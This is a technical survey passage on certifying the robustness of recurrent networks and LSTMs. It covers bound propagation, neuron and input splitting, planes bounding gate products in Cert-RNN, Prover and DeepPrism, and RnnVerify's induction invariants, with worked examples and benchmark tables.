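Linear bound propagation tracks how the output depends on each input without solving linear programs. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes these bounds backward from the output to the inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) developed the approach for feed-forward networks as CROWN, and Ko and colleagues extended it to recurrent networks.

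Take a network that reads two inputs and produces one score at the end:

o = w·h_2 + b_o

h_2 = f(z_2), z_2 = W_hh h_1 + W_hx x′_2 + b_h

h_1 = f(z_1), z_1 = W_hh h_0 + W_hx x′_1 + b_h

Here x′_1 and x′_2 are the altered inputs, w contains the output weights and h_0 is zero. Suppose the verifier already has a pre-activation interval [l, u] for every neuron. On that interval it chooses two lines that enclose f:

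λ_L z + δ_L ≤ f(z) ≤ λ_U z + δ_U

For an unstable ReLU neuron, Lin and Hong bound the ReLU between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is the long side of the triangle, with intercept δ_U = −ul/(u − l). For a stable neuron, both lines coincide with the ReLU.

An upper bound on the score takes three steps:

1. In w·h_2, replace each neuron's output by a line. A neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line. One with a negative coefficient gets its lower line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. Write g_2 for the vector of coefficients times slopes, and k_2 for the sum of coefficients times intercepts. Then o ≤ g_2·z_2 + k_2 + b_o.
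2. Substitute the definition of z_2. The terms in x′_2 and b_h are finished. The hidden state h_1 now has the coefficients g_2 W_hh.
3. Choose lines for h_1 by the signs of these new coefficients, which gives g_1 and k_1, and substitute the definition of z_1.

Only inputs and constants are left:

o ≤ g_1 W_hx x′_1 + g_2 W_hx x′_2 + (g_1 + g_2)·b_h + k_1 + k_2 + b_o

The last task is to maximise this expression over the perturbation sets. As with any linear bound over independent perturbation sets, each step contributes its own maximum. For a per-step ℓ_p limit of ε, Hölder's inequality gives

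max g_t W_hx x′_t = g_t W_hx x_t + ε‖g_t W_hx‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The ℓ_q norm, the dual of the ℓ_p norm, measures how much the bound can rise per unit of change at step t. A lower bound reverses the choice of lines and subtracts the norm term. A longer sequence only requires more rounds of substitution.

In the two-neuron network, o_2 = a_2 − b_2, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. At step 2, a_2 gets its upper line, (2/3)s_2 + 2/3, and b_2 its lower line, (1/3)(s_2 − 1). Together they give o_2 ≤ s_2/3 + 1. Next, s_2 = a_1 + x′_2, because b_1 is 0. The upper line for a_1 is x′_1/2 + 1/2, so

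o_2 ≤ x′_1/6 + x′_2/3 + 7/6

With inputs between −1 and 1, the maximum is 1/6 + 1/3 + 7/6 = 5/3. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bounds on o_2 |
|---|---|
| True range | [0, 1] |
| Triangles with linear programs | [−0.33, 1.33] |
| Parallel lines | [−0.83, 1.67] |
| Intervals | [−1, 2] |

The lower line of an unstable ReLU can have a different slope from the upper one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the form current verifiers use, where the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1 and the verifier searches for the best slope. If the lower line of b_2 has slope 2/3 instead of 1/3, the terms in s_2 cancel and the upper bound falls from 5/3 to 4/3. This equals the bound from the triangles but doesn't require a linear program.

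Back-substitution also prevents wrapping in the linear parts of a network. In Xie and Alanwar's recurrence, it multiplies the matrices together first and takes absolute values only at the end, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. The resulting bounds are the half-widths of the smallest box, at most about 3.03ε and 2.68ε at any horizon.

The derivation assumed that the pre-activation intervals were known. Ko and colleagues compute them with similar derivations, treating each neuron's sum as an output. Bounding a sum at step t means going back through all the earlier steps, so the total work grows with the square of the horizon. The lines depend on the intervals, which depend on ε, so the largest ε that permits a proof has no closed formula. Ko and colleagues therefore find it by binary search.

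For a classifier, Lin and Hong compute a lower bound on the original label's score and a separate upper bound on each rival's score. They certify the sequence if the lower bound is above every upper bound. Bounding the difference between two scores directly would usually be tighter, because anything that raises both scores equally would cancel. Doing so only requires starting the substitution from the difference between the two labels' rows of output weights.

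### Splitting the neurons that matter

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into cases. In the two-neuron network, it can treat s_2 ≥ 1 and s_2 ≤ 1 separately. In the first case, a_2 = s_2 and b_2 = s_2 − 1, so the output is exactly 1. In the second, b_2 is 0 and a_2 is at most (s_2 + 1)/2, which is at most 1. This one split at b_2 lowers the upper bound from 1.67 to 1, the true maximum.

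Splitting every unstable ReLU neuron would make each case linear, as in exact star methods, but could produce just as many cases. The benefit of splitting depends on choosing a few neurons with a large effect. In a recurrent network, splitting an early neuron has an advantage because a tighter interval at one step also tightens the intervals at later steps.

Lin and Hong built a refinement method around this idea. It first computes linear bounds and stops if they certify the sequence. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron with pre-activation interval [l, u] and creates two branches, with intervals [0, u] and [l, 0]. It recomputes the intervals at all later steps and then the bounds on the scores. The method certifies the original sequence as robust only if it certifies both branches. If either branch fails, it splits another neuron, and it returns "unknown" when it reaches a depth limit.

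The method chooses which neurons to split using a gradient-based version of SHAP, a technique that divides a network's output among the quantities that contributed to it. This estimates how much each hidden neuron at each step contributed to the original label's score. The method discards stable neurons, keeps those with the largest contributions, positive or negative, and splits them in order of time. A bad choice wastes time but can't make the verdict unsound, because the attributions are used only to guess where splitting might help.

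Lin and Hong illustrate the procedure with invented numbers for a two-step network and ε = 0.05. Two neurons are unstable, one at step 1 with the interval [−0.04, 0.09] and one at step 2 with [−0.02, 0.05]. The initial lower bound for the original label is 0.18, and the highest upper bound for a rival is 0.21, so the method can't certify the sequence. It ranks the step-1 neuron higher and splits it.

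| | Lower bound, original label | Highest upper bound, rivals | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 0.18 | 0.21 | no |
| Positive branch | 0.23 | 0.19 | yes |
| Negative branch | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes |

Since every permitted sequence falls into one of the two branches, the original sequence is robust. The step-2 neuron does not need to be split. The step-1 neuron also has the larger gap between its lines, about 0.028 compared with 0.014 for the step-2 neuron.

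A split can improve the bounds less than it could because other neurons at the same step keep their old intervals, and the formula with ε‖·‖_q still maximises over the whole perturbation set, including sequences that belong to the other branch. For the two-neuron network, this method would give an upper bound of 2 in the branch where s_2 ≤ 1, which is worse than the 1.67 before the split. The new bound is still valid, and a verifier can avoid loosening the bound by keeping the better of the old and new ones. But even splitting every neuron would not make the procedure complete unless it also applied the split constraints to the inputs.

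For tanh and sigmoid, zero is not always the best place to split, so Lin and Hong's alternative rule picks the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two resulting intervals. For ReLU, this point is zero. Searching for the point takes time at every split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, reduce this time by optimising the split points in advance and storing them in a lookup table.

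### What splitting recovered

Lin and Hong tested the method on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, cutting each image into a sequence of 8 to 32 steps. They trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons and used the first 50 test images. For each image, they raised the per-step ℓ_2 limit in increments of 0.001 until plain linear bounds failed, then tried splitting at that limit. They considered only the five highest-ranked neurons and allowed at most 31 splits. The table shows how many of the failures the method recovered for ReLU networks.

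| Steps | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Across the four widths, the method recovered 60 percent of failures at 8 steps and 26 percent at 32. Lin and Hong attribute the drop to the fixed number of splits, which removes a smaller share of the error when more steps contribute to it. This is plausible because 8 steps of 32 neurons give 256 places where a neuron could be unstable, and 32 steps of 128 neurons give 4,096, but the method considers five in both cases. The experiment did not vary the number of splits, so it doesn't show how many of the longer sequences more splits would have recovered.

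A recovery is also a modest gain, since it means that splitting certified the image at the first limit where plain bounds had failed, usually 0.001 above their last success. The counts don't measure how much further the certified limit could rise. Some of the unrecovered images may have real counterexamples, which splitting can't remove.

On handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes, with 30 to 45 steps, the pattern was similar but less regular. For ReLU networks with 32 neurons, 24 of 50 failures were recovered at 30 steps and 11 at 45. With 128 neurons, the counts were 4 and 6. Narrow tanh networks did better than narrow ReLU ones. With 16 neurons, the tanh counts were 30 at 30 steps and 16 at 45, compared with 20 and 5 for ReLU. With 128 neurons, at most 3 failures were recovered for tanh networks. Lin and Hong suggest that tightening a few curves is enough to change the outcome in a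 narrow network, while a wide network benefits more from the exactness that splitting gives a ReLU neuron.

Refinement took longer than plain bounds in every setting, especially for tanh, where each branch needs new bounding lines even for the neuron that was split. The attribution scores took a smaller share of the time because the method computes them once per image. They depend on randomly perturbed sequences, so a different random seed could change which neurons the method splits. The experiments don't include repeated training runs, so small differences between cells of the table may not be meaningful.

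Lin and Hong also tried the method on small LSTMs with 4 to 32 hidden units, which read handwritten digits in at most seven steps. They used the area rule to choose split points. Across the four widths, splitting recovered 70 of 127 failures at one step, 112 of 176 at two, 89 of 200 at four and 42 of 200 at seven. The recovery rate starts to fall much earlier than for the simpler networks, because every time step of an LSTM adds the relaxation error of four gates.

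## Bounding the gates of LSTM and GRU networks

An LSTM multiplies uncertain quantities together at every step. If i_t, f_t, o_t and g_t are four weighted sums, each computed from x_t and h_{t−1} with its own weights and bias, the update is

c_t = σ(f_t)·c_{t−1} + σ(i_t)·tanh(g_t)

h_t = σ(o_t)·tanh(c_t)

with all products taken coordinate by coordinate. Here σ(f_t) is the forget gate, σ(i_t) the input gate and σ(o_t) the output gate. The weighted sums are linear, so a verifier can carry them exactly. The difficulty lies in two kinds of product, σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y.

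A GRU has the same two products. In a common form, with weighted sums r_t and z_t for its gates, it computes

n_t = W x_t + b + σ(r_t)·(U h_{t−1} + d)

h_t = σ(−z_t)·tanh(n_t) + σ(z_t)·h_{t−1}

where W, U, b and d contain weights and biases. The two weights in the second line add up to 1, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and a verifier that bounds the products separately loses this fact. Suppose tanh(n_t) and h_{t−1} are both exactly 0.5 and z_t lies between −2 and 2. The new state is then exactly 0.5. Separate intervals for the two products give [0.12, 0.88], and separate linear bounds give [0.47, 0.53]. Rewriting the line as tanh(n_t) + σ(z_t)·(h_{t−1} − tanh(n_t)) leaves one gate product and gives 0.5.

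There is less evidence on GRUs than on LSTMs. Ko and colleagues derive bounds for both, but their main experiments use only plain recurrent networks and LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues expect their LSTM method to extend easily to GRUs.

### Why a plane cannot fit closely

For a function of one variable, the verifier needs a line above and a line below. A product of two variables needs two planes:

A_L x + B_L y + C_L ≤ σ(x)·y ≤ A_U x + B_U y + C_U

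The surface σ(x)·y is a saddle everywhere, curving upwards in some directions and downwards in others, because the determinant of its matrix of second derivatives, −[σ(x)(1 − σ(x))]², is always negative. The curvature of the other surface, σ(x)·tanh(y), changes from place to place.

When x ranges from −2 to 2 and y from −1 to 1, the surface σ(x)y has height 0.881 at the corner (2, 1) and −0.119 at the opposite corner (−2, −1). A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners, so every valid upper plane is at least 0.381 high there. The other two corners have heights −0.881 and 0.119, so every valid lower plane is at most −0.381 at the centre. The gap between the planes is therefore at least 0.76 at the centre, where the true value is 0, for any pair of valid planes.

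Each memory unit has three such products per step. An LSTM with 32 units that reads seven steps has up to 672 of them.

### POPQORN and gradient descent

Ko and colleagues' program POPQORN (2019) extended backward substitution to these products. Starting from an output score, it replaces each σ(o_t)·tanh(c_t) with a plane, which leaves terms in o_t and c_t. The o_t terms are linear in x_t and h_{t−1}. For c_t it substitutes two more planes, one per product, leaving terms in x_t, h_{t−1} and c_{t−1}. It therefore carries two sets of coefficients back to the previous step, one for the hidden state and one for the cell state. At the first step only inputs and constants remain, and the dual norm gives the bound.

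Valid planes always exist, since a flat plane at the surface's maximum is an upper bound. To find better ones, POPQORN solves a constrained optimisation problem by gradient descent for each product. On LSTMs with 32 units that read sliced images of handwritten digits, with every slice perturbed, it gave these average ℓ∞ radii:

| Steps | Certified radius | Radius at which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
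| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

From 4 to 14 steps, the certified radius halves, but the attack needs a larger change to succeed. This suggests that the bounds get looser rather than that the longer networks are more fragile, although a better attack might have caused failures with smaller changes. Certifying 1,000 samples on 16 GPUs took about four hours for 4 steps and a day for 14.

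### Cert-RNN and shared coefficients

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the numerical search with formulas. It encloses the possible states in a zonotope, whose shared coefficients preserve relations between variables. For example, if a = 1 + 0.3e and b = 0.5 + 0.3e, where the shared coefficient e lies between −1 and 1, then a − b is exactly 0.5, whereas separate intervals for a and b would allow any value from −0.1 to 1.1.

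The upper and lower planes of each product must be parallel for the result to remain a zonotope. The product then becomes a linear expression in the old coefficients plus one new coefficient, whose size is half the distance between the planes. Du and colleagues work out the slopes and offsets in nine cases, according to the signs of the two inputs. The method still loses some relations between x and y because it first encloses the possible pairs (x, y) in a rectangle and then fits the planes to that rectangle.

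Their comparison with POPQORN perturbs one step at a time and takes the smallest radius over all steps. The LSTMs again have 32 units and classify handwritten digits. The times are the reported averages in minutes.

| Steps | POPQORN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN time | Cert-RNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 46.8 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.0147 | 0.0176 | 150.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 551.7 | 29.2 |
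| 7 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,522.8 | 91.0 |

Cert-RNN is 17 to 19 times faster throughout, but its advantage in radius nearly disappears by four steps. Du and colleagues say Cert-RNN's radii are larger because POPQORN uses interval arithmetic and loses the relations between variables. That is only partly right, because POPQORN's backward substitution also expresses every bound in terms of the shared inputs. Du and colleagues also say that POPQORN cannot handle changes to every step at once, but Ko and colleagues use it for this in their main experiment.

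One of the nine formulas can give an upper plane that falls below the surface when x and y are both non-negative. Du and colleagues treat σ(x)·tanh(y) as concave in this case and make the plane tangent to the surface, but the surface is not concave near x = 0 or y = 0. For x and y between 0 and 1, the formula gives slopes of 0.088 in x and 0.469 in y and a point of tangency near (0.14, 0.37), which is a saddle point of the difference between surface and plane. At (1, 0.69), the plane has height 0.415 and the surface 0.437, so a verifier that used the formula as printed would not be sound on this rectangle.

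Both groups also rank words by how far a word's embedding can move before the proof fails. In a comment that begins "this is a stupid idea", Cert-RNN computes the smallest radius, 0.0178, for "stupid". Du and colleagues cite this as agreement with human judgement. But the radii for "this" and "idea" are almost as small, at 0.0183 each, and the radius for the comment's last word, "page", is 0.0564. Much of the ranking follows position in the sentence, as it did for the image slices.

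### Prover's exact correction

Prover (Ryou et al., 2021) finds a good plane and makes it valid in separate steps. To find a lower plane for σ(x)·tanh(y), it samples 100 random points in the rectangle and solves a small linear program for the plane's coefficients A, B and C. The program minimises the total distance between the plane and the surface at those points while keeping the plane below the surface at each of them.

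Between the sampled points the plane may still poke through. Prover therefore computes the exact minimum over the whole rectangle of

F(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (Ax + By + C)

and adds it to C. A negative minimum lowers the plane until it just touches the surface. A smooth function on a rectangle has its minimum at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at a stationary point inside. Inside, both partial derivatives are zero:

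s(1 − s)·tanh(y) = A and s(1 − tanh²(y)) = B, where s = σ(x)

Eliminating tanh(y) leaves a fourth-degree equation in s, so only a few candidates need testing. For σ(x)·y, the interior can be skipped because any critical point there is a saddle, not a minimum. This correction includes the edges, which the Cert-RNN formula omits. The plane is valid for any number of samples, but more samples bring it closer to the plane with the smallest average distance.

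In a test of a 32-unit LSTM on ten images of digits, each cut into seven slices, Prover certified larger perturbations than POPQORN at every slice. For the first slice, Prover took 65 seconds per image with one plane per bound, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

### The tightest plane can be the wrong one

Prover's linear program optimizes a plane's average fit over the rectangle, but the final bound depends on the plane's height at the combinations of x and y that determine the worst output.

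In the saddle example, suppose both variables come from the same input s between −1 and 1, with x = −2s and y = s. The true maximum of σ(x)·y is then about 0.14. All three of these upper planes are valid on the rectangle:

| Upper plane | Height at the centre | Bound on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.381 + 0.5y | 0.381 | 0.881 |
| 0.381 + 0.1x + 0.3y | 0.381 | 0.481 |
| 0.384 + 0.125x + 0.25y | 0.384 | 0.384 |

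A plane's average height over the rectangle equals its height at the centre, so the first two planes fit equally well and no valid plane fits better, but their bounds differ by 0.4. The third plane fits slightly worse but gives the best bound, because its two slopes cancel along the line x = −2s. If x were 2s instead, all three planes would give a bound of about 0.88. No plane chosen from the rectangle alone can give the best bound in both cases.

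Prover prepares five candidates for each bound. One comes from samples of the whole rectangle, and four come from samples of the triangles made by cutting it along each diagonal. Prover uses a weighted average of the five, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Any such average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Prover can adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the final margin. It repeats this for each rival label, for up to 100 rounds.

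Ryou and colleagues illustrate the gain with a single LSTM cell that has two units, a starting state of zero and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2. All gates of the first unit have the weighted sum x, and all gates of the second have 0.5x + 1. The classifier is robust if h_2 − h_1 is positive for every x. Its true minimum is about 0.10, at x = 1.2. The best-fitting single planes are

h_2 ≥ 0.04 o_2 + 0.46 c_2 + 0.01, c_2 ≥ 0.07 i_2 + 0.27 g_2 + 0.09

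h_1 ≤ −0.09 o_1 + 0.66 c_1 + 0.14, c_1 ≤ −0.04 i_1 + 0.38 g_1 + 0.25

Substituting the cell states and then the weighted sums gives

h_2 ≥ 0.098x + 0.248, h_1 ≤ 0.134x + 0.305

h_2 − h_1 ≥ −0.036x − 0.057

At x = 1.2 this is about −0.10. Ryou and colleagues report −0.11, and rounding in the printed coefficients can account for the difference. Either way the bound is negative and the proof fails. (The paper's interval for c_2, [−0.79, 0.62], must be a misprint, because c_2 reaches 0.77 at x = 1.2.)

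For the lower bound on h_2, three of the five candidates are the plane above and the other two are 0.13 o_2 + 0.63 c_2 − 0.17. At x = −1.2 the first plane is almost exact and the second is 0.11 too low. At x = 1.2, where the proof is failing, the first is 0.11 too low and the second only 0.02. Gradient descent puts 69 percent of the weight on the second plane, which gives

h_2 ≥ 0.10 o_2 + 0.58 c_2 − 0.11

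With similar adjustments to the other planes, the bound on h_2 − h_1 rises to 0.01 and the certification succeeds.

The gain on trained networks depends on their shape. The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified digit images Prover certified with ε = 0.01 at every step, and the average time with mixed planes.

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | Single planes | Mixed planes | Seconds |
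|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Mixing adds little with one layer but 30 points with three, probably because there are more products between a plane and the final margin, so a poor local choice has more chances to worsen the result. Mixing also helps more when perturbations are larger. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.013, single planes certified 39 percent and mixed planes 89 percent. Even with mixing, increasing the length from four steps to seven lowered the certified share by 28 points.

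### From a sound wave to a verdict

Speech classifiers add nonlinear operations before the LSTM. Ryou and colleagues bound the whole path from the raw samples, where they set the decibel limit, in four stages:

1. Filtering, windowing and the Fourier transform, which converts each frame into frequencies, are all linear and combine into one matrix.
2. Squaring each result gives the energy.
3. A second matrix adds the energies within each frequency band.
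4. A logarithm compresses the scale.

Only squaring and the logarithm need relaxation. On an interval [l, u], the curve x² lies below the straight line joining its ends and above its tangent at the midpoint. However, this tangent can become negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. On [1, 4], for example, the midpoint tangent is 5x − 6.25, which is −1.25 at x = 1. Prover instead uses a tangent that is almost exactly zero at that end, close to 4x − 4. If the interval contains zero, the lower bound is 0. The logarithm curves the other way, so the line joining its ends is the lower bound and the midpoint tangent is the upper bound.

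The first test used spoken digits, 14.7 frames long on average. The network had a layer of 40 ReLU neurons followed by two LSTM layers of 32 units, and was 83.6 percent accurate. With single planes, Prover certified 86 percent of 100 correctly classified recordings against perturbations at −90 dB and 70 percent at −80 dB. These shares fell to 61 and 20 percent when intervals replaced the linear bounds on squaring and the logarithm. Neighbouring frequencies depend on the same samples, and intervals lose that dependence before the input reaches the LSTM. At −70 dB, mixed planes certified twice as many recordings as single planes.

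A harder test used a network with two LSTM layers of 50 units, which classified 35 spoken commands with 80 percent accuracy. With mixed planes, the certification rate was 75 percent for perturbations up to −110 dB and 46 percent for perturbations up to −100 dB. Both limits are below the smallest step of 16-bit audio. Each proof needs 34 comparisons, one for each of the other labels, and Prover tunes its planes separately for each comparison. A much larger motion-sensor network, with four layers of 256 units, took less time to verify than the speech networks because it had only six labels.

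### Flatter planes

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) returned to the choice of a single plane. Its verifier, DeepPrism, treats the upper and lower planes over the rectangle as the slanted ends of a box and minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is the distance between the planes at the centre, which is proportional to the box's volume. The second, a stand-in for surface area, adds up how far each plane's corners are from its height at the centre.

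Each term and each constraint in the formula involves only one plane, so the joint problem splits into two separate ones. The formula therefore does not support Lin and colleagues' argument that solving for both planes together exploits the relationship between them. Minimising volume alone would give the same planes that Prover approaches as it takes more samples, so any improvement over Prover must come from less sampling error or from the second term.

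For a plane with slopes A and B on a rectangle with half-widths r_x and r_y, the second term equals 4 max(|A| r_x, |B| r_y), so it penalises steepness. With the weights that Lin and colleagues chose, 0.674 for the centre distance and 0.326 for the corner term, the penalty is so strong that a plane sloping in only one direction always scores worse than a flat one. Flatter planes leave a larger volume between the plane and the surface, but they do not rise as far above the surface at a single corner, where the worst case tends to occur.

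The improvement was large on digit images with ε = 0.012. The results in both columns were computed with single planes, and average run times ranged from 1.5 to 6.2 seconds.

| Steps | Units per layer | LSTM layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% |

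DeepPrism's advantage over Prover nearly disappeared on speech. It certified 72 percent of spoken digits at −80 dB, compared with 70 percent for Prover, and 46 percent of spoken commands at −100 dB, compared with 44 percent. On film reviews, with ε = 0.07 on the word embeddings, DeepPrism certified 59 percent and Prover 48 percent.

The two methods also produce similar results when both mix several planes, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Gradient descent can correct a poor starting plane, so the starting plane matters less than the set of candidate planes. For the three-layer network at ε = 0.014, DeepPrism certified 49 percent with candidates from four triangles, 71 percent with four smaller rectangles and 83 percent with sixteen, while the time rose from 30 to 72 seconds. For the one-layer network, the same change raised the share only from 70 to 72 percent.

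### Splitting the inputs to a gate

Splitting also works on products. In the saddle example, dividing the range of x at 0 halves the smallest possible gap at the centre, from 0.76 to 0.38 in each branch. Shi and colleagues built this kind of splitting into GenBaB, a branch-and-bound method in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2023 and 2024 verification competitions.

GenBaB splits the range of a quantity that enters a nonlinear operation, not the operation itself. This suits LSTMs because the cell state c_t enters two nonlinear operations, tanh(c_t) at the current step and σ(f_{t+1})·c_t at the next, so one split tightens the bounds on both. To choose among the many possible splits, GenBaB estimates the final bound that each would give. It saves time by reusing linear bounds from the first pass, which express every intermediate quantity directly in terms of the inputs. GenBaB also prepares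 a table of split points once per network, which took 761 seconds for an LSTM.

Shi and colleagues tested the hardest digit network from Ryou and colleagues' main experiments and two of their own LSTMs for CIFAR10 photographs, allowing up to 300 seconds per image. They removed the photographs that plain linear bounds could certify or an attack could get misclassified, so the CIFAR10 rows contain only difficult cases. The table gives the number certified out of 100.

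| Data | Steps | Units | ε | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Not broken by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 7 | 32 | 0.01 | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 32 | 1/255 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 64 | 1/255 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the digits, α,β-CROWN verified 19 more images than Prover without any splitting. Both verifiers tune their linear bounds to the final margin, so how they do this evidently matters a great deal. Splitting added only two more images. It helped far more on a small non-recurrent vision transformer, where it raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. An LSTM may need many splits before the bound on the margin improves, because every step adds new products whose bounds a single split does not tighten. After 300 seconds per image, 80 of the 100 photographs for the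 smaller CIFAR10 network and 86 for the larger one had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

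## Guarantees whose cost does not grow with sequence length

Unrolling, star sets and backward substitution all process the time steps one after another, so longer sequences take more computation. A proof by induction avoids this. If the starting state satisfies a constraint and one step of the network always preserves it, the constraint holds after any number of steps, so the verifier only has to check a single step. This loses precision because a constraint simple enough to check this way usually allows hidden states that the network cannot reach.

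### Invariants that grow with time

An invariant is a constraint that holds at the start and continues to hold after every step. To prove robustness, it must also rule out every unsafe output. Jacoby and colleagues built RnnVerify around invariants. The tool replaces the recurrent network with a "snapshot network", a feed-forward network that computes one step at an unspecified time. The previous hidden state becomes an ordinary input m, and an extra input t represents the time. The invariant bounds m by a linear function of t.

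Take the earlier query about the one-neuron network, with inputs between −3 and 3 and outputs of 16 or more unsafe at any of five steps. The candidate invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at step 1, where both sides are 0. RnnVerify then sends two queries to a feed-forward verifier:

1. Can inputs with −3 ≤ x ≤ 3 and m ≤ 3(t − 1) give ReLU(m + x) > 3t? They cannot, because m + x is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. The constraint therefore holds at the next step too.
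2. Can the same inputs, with 1 ≤ t ≤ 5, give an output of at least 16? They cannot, because the output is at most 3 × 4 + 3 = 15.

Together, the answers prove the property. A longer horizon would change only the upper limit on t, so the network in the query would stay the same size.

For a single memory unit, RnnVerify finds the slope by binary search. Searching between 0 and 8, it would first try 4, which passes the first query but fails the second because the invariant is too weak to rule out an output of 19. It would then try 2, which fails the first query because 2(t − 1) + 3 is more than 2t. The next candidate, 3, passes both queries.

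A bound can be true of every reachable state and still fail the first query, because the query starts from every state the bound allows. An example in the appendix of Jacoby and colleagues' paper uses a bound that fails this way. The example adds a second neuron that sums the first neuron's outputs, and bounds the second neuron's memory by 9(t − 1) over five steps. The bound is true, since the second neuron's values cannot exceed 3, 9, 18, 30 and 45 at those steps. At step 4, however, the bound allows a memory of 27, to which the first neuron can add 12. The total of 39 exceeds the 36 allowed at step 5. A bound of 12(t − 1) would pass the query, but it would allow an output of 63 at step 5, so RnnVerify could not prove the example's requirement that the output stay below 60.

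When a layer has several memory units, the bound on each unit depends on the bounds on the others. RnnVerify therefore chooses all the slopes in a layer at once with a mixed-integer program that minimizes the gaps between upper and lower bounds. This program has constraints for every time step, so its size grows with the horizon. But it covers only one layer at a time, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck. RnnVerify spent 85 percent of its time checking whether candidate invariants were valid.

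### What RnnVerify proved

RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds to solve the 180-step query that RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. On the six larger networks, it proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67 percent, and returned no conclusion for the other 931. The median running time was 5.39 seconds, the mean 48.67 and the maximum 5,701. Later work disputes some of the "robust" verdicts. The table shows how many of the 25 inputs were proved robust and the average time per input.

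| Network | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N_{2,0} | 25 (0.2 s) | 25 (5.6 s) | 25 (7.1 s) | 25 (8.6 s) |
| N_{2,2} | 25 (0.7 s) | 25 (30.0 s) | 25 (10.7 s) | 25 (15.2 s) |
| N_{4,0} | 25 (0.6 s) | 25 (24.2 s) | 14 (82.3 s) | 12 (264.4 s) |
| N_{4,2} | 25 (0.6 s) | 19 (49.0 s) | 16 (240.0 s) | 15 (24.3 s) |
| N_{4,4} | 25 (1.1 s) | 25 (11.6 s) | 8 (4.0 s) | 8 (8.2 s) |
| N_{8,0} | 25 (1.8 s) | 2 (12.6 s) | 2 (33.1 s) | 2 (71.3 s) |

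The running time varies with the horizon but doesn't grow exponentially, and for N_{4,2} it fell as the horizon increased from 10 to 20 steps. The main drawback of a longer horizon is that fewer proofs succeed. For N_{8,0}, the number of successful proofs had already dropped from 25 to 5 at the third step.

Jacoby and colleagues explain that the bounds keep growing with t, while the neurons' values usually do not. A neuron with a recurrent weight of 0.5 shows the difference:

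h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t), with 0.9 ≤ x_t ≤ 1.1

The network's state never exceeds 2.2, because a previous state of at most 2.2 gives a next state of at most 0.5 × 2.2 + 1.1 = 2.2. RnnVerify's template, m ≤ α(t − 1), cannot express a positive constant bound because its right-hand side is 0 at the first step. The smallest valid α is 1.1, which limits the output to 11.6 at step 20 and 55.6 at step 100. The constant constraint m ≤ 2.2 is also an invariant and is much tighter at both steps.

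RnnVerify also needs a single description of the inputs that applies at every step, although the permitted range may change linearly with t. The speaker-recognition benchmark meets this requirement because each input repeats unchanged. In a real recording, the perturbation set X_t moves with the signal. If readings vary between −1 and 1, a box containing every X_t runs from −1 − ε to 1 + ε, so a proof for that box would have to cover every signal in that range, rather than only small changes to one signal.

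### Invariants with a fixed shape

Zhang and colleagues look for invariants that do not depend on time. Their networks, which classify the direction of moving dots, have seven hidden neurons and run for 110 steps. The steps are divided into phases, and the set of permitted inputs stays the same within each phase. The verifier starts with a polytope of reachable states and computes where one step can take them. If the result lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant for the rest of the phase. Otherwise, the verifier moves the polytope's faces outward to enclose the result and repeats the check. If the polytope grows until it includes unsafe states, the verifier takes one exact step and starts a new search from there.

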